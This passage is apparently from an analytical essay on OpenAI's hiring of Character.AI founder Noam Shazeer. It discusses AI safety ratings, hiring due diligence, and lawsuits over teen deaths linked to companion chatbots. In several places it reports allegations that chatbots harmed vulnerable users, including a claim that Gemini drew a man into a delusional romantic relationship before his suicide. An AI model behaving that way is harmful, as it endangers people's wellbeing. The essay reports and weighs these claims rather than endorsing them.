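OpenAI might lose staff if they dislike what it does. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* describes work by Mark DesJardine and Forrest Briscoe on companies that had been punished for wrongdoing. Violations amounting to 5 per cent of a company's annual revenue were associated with an increase in staff turnover of about 4 per cent, and employees tended to leave for companies with cleaner records. Hiring a controversial colleague is much milder than a penalty on that scale, and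 there are no reports of anyone leaving OpenAI over Shazeer.

The argument about the industry will be stronger if other labs keep giving senior jobs to companion-chatbot founders with similar records. But if investors or employers start asking founders how they protect children, the lawsuits will already have had some deterrent effect.

### How safety ratings treat a hire

Someone who doubts that a lab's safety can be judged from one hire might look at a published rating instead. The most detailed is probably the *AI Safety Index*. The Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition in July and still listed it as current in early December. It uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and gave letter grades for the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators as they thought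 best. The institute averaged the grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both got a C. (OpenAI scored 2.28 out of 4.3, which is listed as a C in the main table but a C+ in a passage of the text.) So Shazeer moved between labs with similar ratings, with OpenAI slightly ahead. The ratings are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that he moved to a more reckless company.

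None of the 37 indicators concerns hiring. Evidence collection also ended on 3 June, two weeks before Shazeer announced his move, so the experts couldn't have considered it informally. They did consider at least one departure, OpenAI's alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister, as a sign that the company's treatment of whistleblowers didn't match its policy. It makes sense to give such cases more weight than a hire, because punishing someone for raising concerns directly affects whether others will speak up.

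The lawsuits against Character.AI affect Google's grade rather than OpenAI's. The 2026 edition added an indicator for major safety incidents, and its entry for Google DeepMind lists Garcia's case and the four others that the defendants settled along with it. The list includes the Peralta family's suit, so that suit was very probably among those settled. Several case titles include Shazeer's name. The experts mentioned these lawsuits when explaining Google's C for current harms, and the Raine case when explaining OpenAI's C.

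This is reasonable, since Google was a defendant and OpenAI had nothing to do with Character.AI. But it means Shazeer's record stays in his former employer's entry when he changes jobs. A reader checking whether OpenAI took on a risk by hiring him would find nothing about it in OpenAI's entry.

Adding an indicator for hiring would make little difference to the overall score. If the experts lowered OpenAI's governance grade from C to C- because of the appointment, that would be a drop of 0.3 points in one of six areas, and the overall score would fall from 2.28 to 2.23. The indicator would also be hard to apply fairly, because the experts would have to judge individuals on allegations that no court has decided.

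The institute concedes that its method may undervalue important but hard-to-measure factors, such as safety culture. It relies mainly on public documents, has to assume that the companies' official reports are true, and says its measures of current harm probably understate the real amount. These limits are serious for anyone worried about companion chatbots, because benchmarks miss harms like dependency that develops slowly.

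Other ratings test the models instead of reviewing companies' paperwork. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a tracker that examines how leading models behave as autonomous agents. It found large differences between them, and the worst results came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A test like this could eventually detect a change at OpenAI. But it can't reflect a new employee's work until a model he has worked on comes out, and even then it couldn't separate his influence from that of hundreds of colleagues.

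Auditors with access to a lab's internal records could learn more than either kind of rating shows. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could in principle check who approves a release and how often leaders overrule objections. That would be far better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the hiring of one researcher, if the audits cover these questions and somebody publishes the findings.

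### Google's decision and OpenAI's

On the public record, OpenAI had far more warning than Google when it hired Shazeer. Google rehired him in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. OpenAI hired him in June 2026, after six lawsuits had named him personally, he had agreed to settle five of them, and Character.AI had stopped minors from having open-ended chats.

OpenAI's decision is the more informative of the two. In August 2024, a lab that put safety first had little public reason to turn Shazeer down, so it might well have hired him too. By June 2026, a careful lab had reasons to hesitate, even if it eventually hired him.

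The timing only partly excuses Google. Both children had already died by August 2024, and while negotiating a $2.7 billion deal, Google could have asked how many minors used the app and what happened when they mentioned suicide. Google had itself turned down an earlier version of the chatbot, so it knew better than most companies what to ask. It isn't public whether Google asked. OpenAI had more public information than Google but probably less chance to investigate, because it was hiring one person from a competitor and had no obvious right to see Character.AI's records.

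Google kept Shazeer for twenty months after Garcia's lawsuit. He helped lead Gemini, which is a public chatbot like Character.AI, and that job gave him more influence over a consumer product than his reported role at OpenAI. Critics who worry mainly about his power over products should arguably be more troubled that Google kept him in that job than that OpenAI hired him.

Google has since faced a similar claim over Gemini. In 2026 Joel Gavalas sued the company over the death of his son Jonathan, 36, who took his own life in October 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Gavalas alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into what seemed to be a romantic relationship with a sentient being. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis line many times.

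The case over that death is weak evidence of what happens when a lab puts Shazeer in a senior position, although he was one of Gemini's leaders at the time. The allegations are unproved, Gemini had two other technical leaders and a very large staff, and nothing public connects Shazeer with its safeguards. OpenAI faced similar claims over ChatGPT when he did not work there. Chatbots that hold long, warm conversations seem to attract these lawsuits regardless of who builds them.

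### Fairness and the duty to ask questions

Shazeer has settled some lawsuits and is still defending others, but he hasn't lost one. If labs refused to employ anyone in that position, even a weak lawsuit could end a career. Lawyers also have practical reasons to name a wealthy founder as a defendant, so naming him proves little.

Groysberg and colleagues' study of executives shows how easily suspicion spreads to people who did nothing wrong. Many former Character.AI employees are in a similar position. An engineer who joined in 2025 had no part in what happened to Sewell Setzer or Juliana Peralta, and it would be unjust for that engineer to earn less because of it. Critics of Shazeer should base their objection on his decisions as chief executive, not on the company's name.

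On the other hand, the presumption of innocence limits what the state can do to someone, not whom an employer can turn down, and nobody has a right to a job at OpenAI. Employers routinely act on evidence that would not persuade a jury, and sometimes they are legally expected to look for it. In most American states, an employer can be liable for negligent hiring if an employee's unfitness for a particular job caused an injury and the employer knew of that unfitness or would have learned of it from a reasonable check.

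How much OpenAI should check therefore depends on the job. For research on model architecture, it needed to know whether Shazeer was honest and could do the work. If it ever wants him to run a product that teenagers use, it should first find out what he knew about children on Character.AI and whether he rejected safeguards that his staff proposed. Former members of Character.AI's safety team could help answer both questions, though confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say.

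Even a thorough check might not reassure outsiders. Groysberg and colleagues point out that when an employer investigates a candidate and finds nothing wrong, only that employer learns the result. This helps explain the lower pay in their study, because a firm that has cleared a candidate can offer less, knowing that its rivals still have doubts. In Shazeer's case, the public can't tell whether OpenAI investigated carefully or didn't ask at all.

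OpenAI would have good reasons not to publish what it found, since Kentucky's lawyers would want to read it. But it could say what authority Shazeer has over releases and the rules for minors without discussing his past. Limiting that authority would be fairer than refusing to hire him, because OpenAI wouldn't have to decide whether the allegations are true. It would also protect users better than a background check that nobody outside OpenAI can see.
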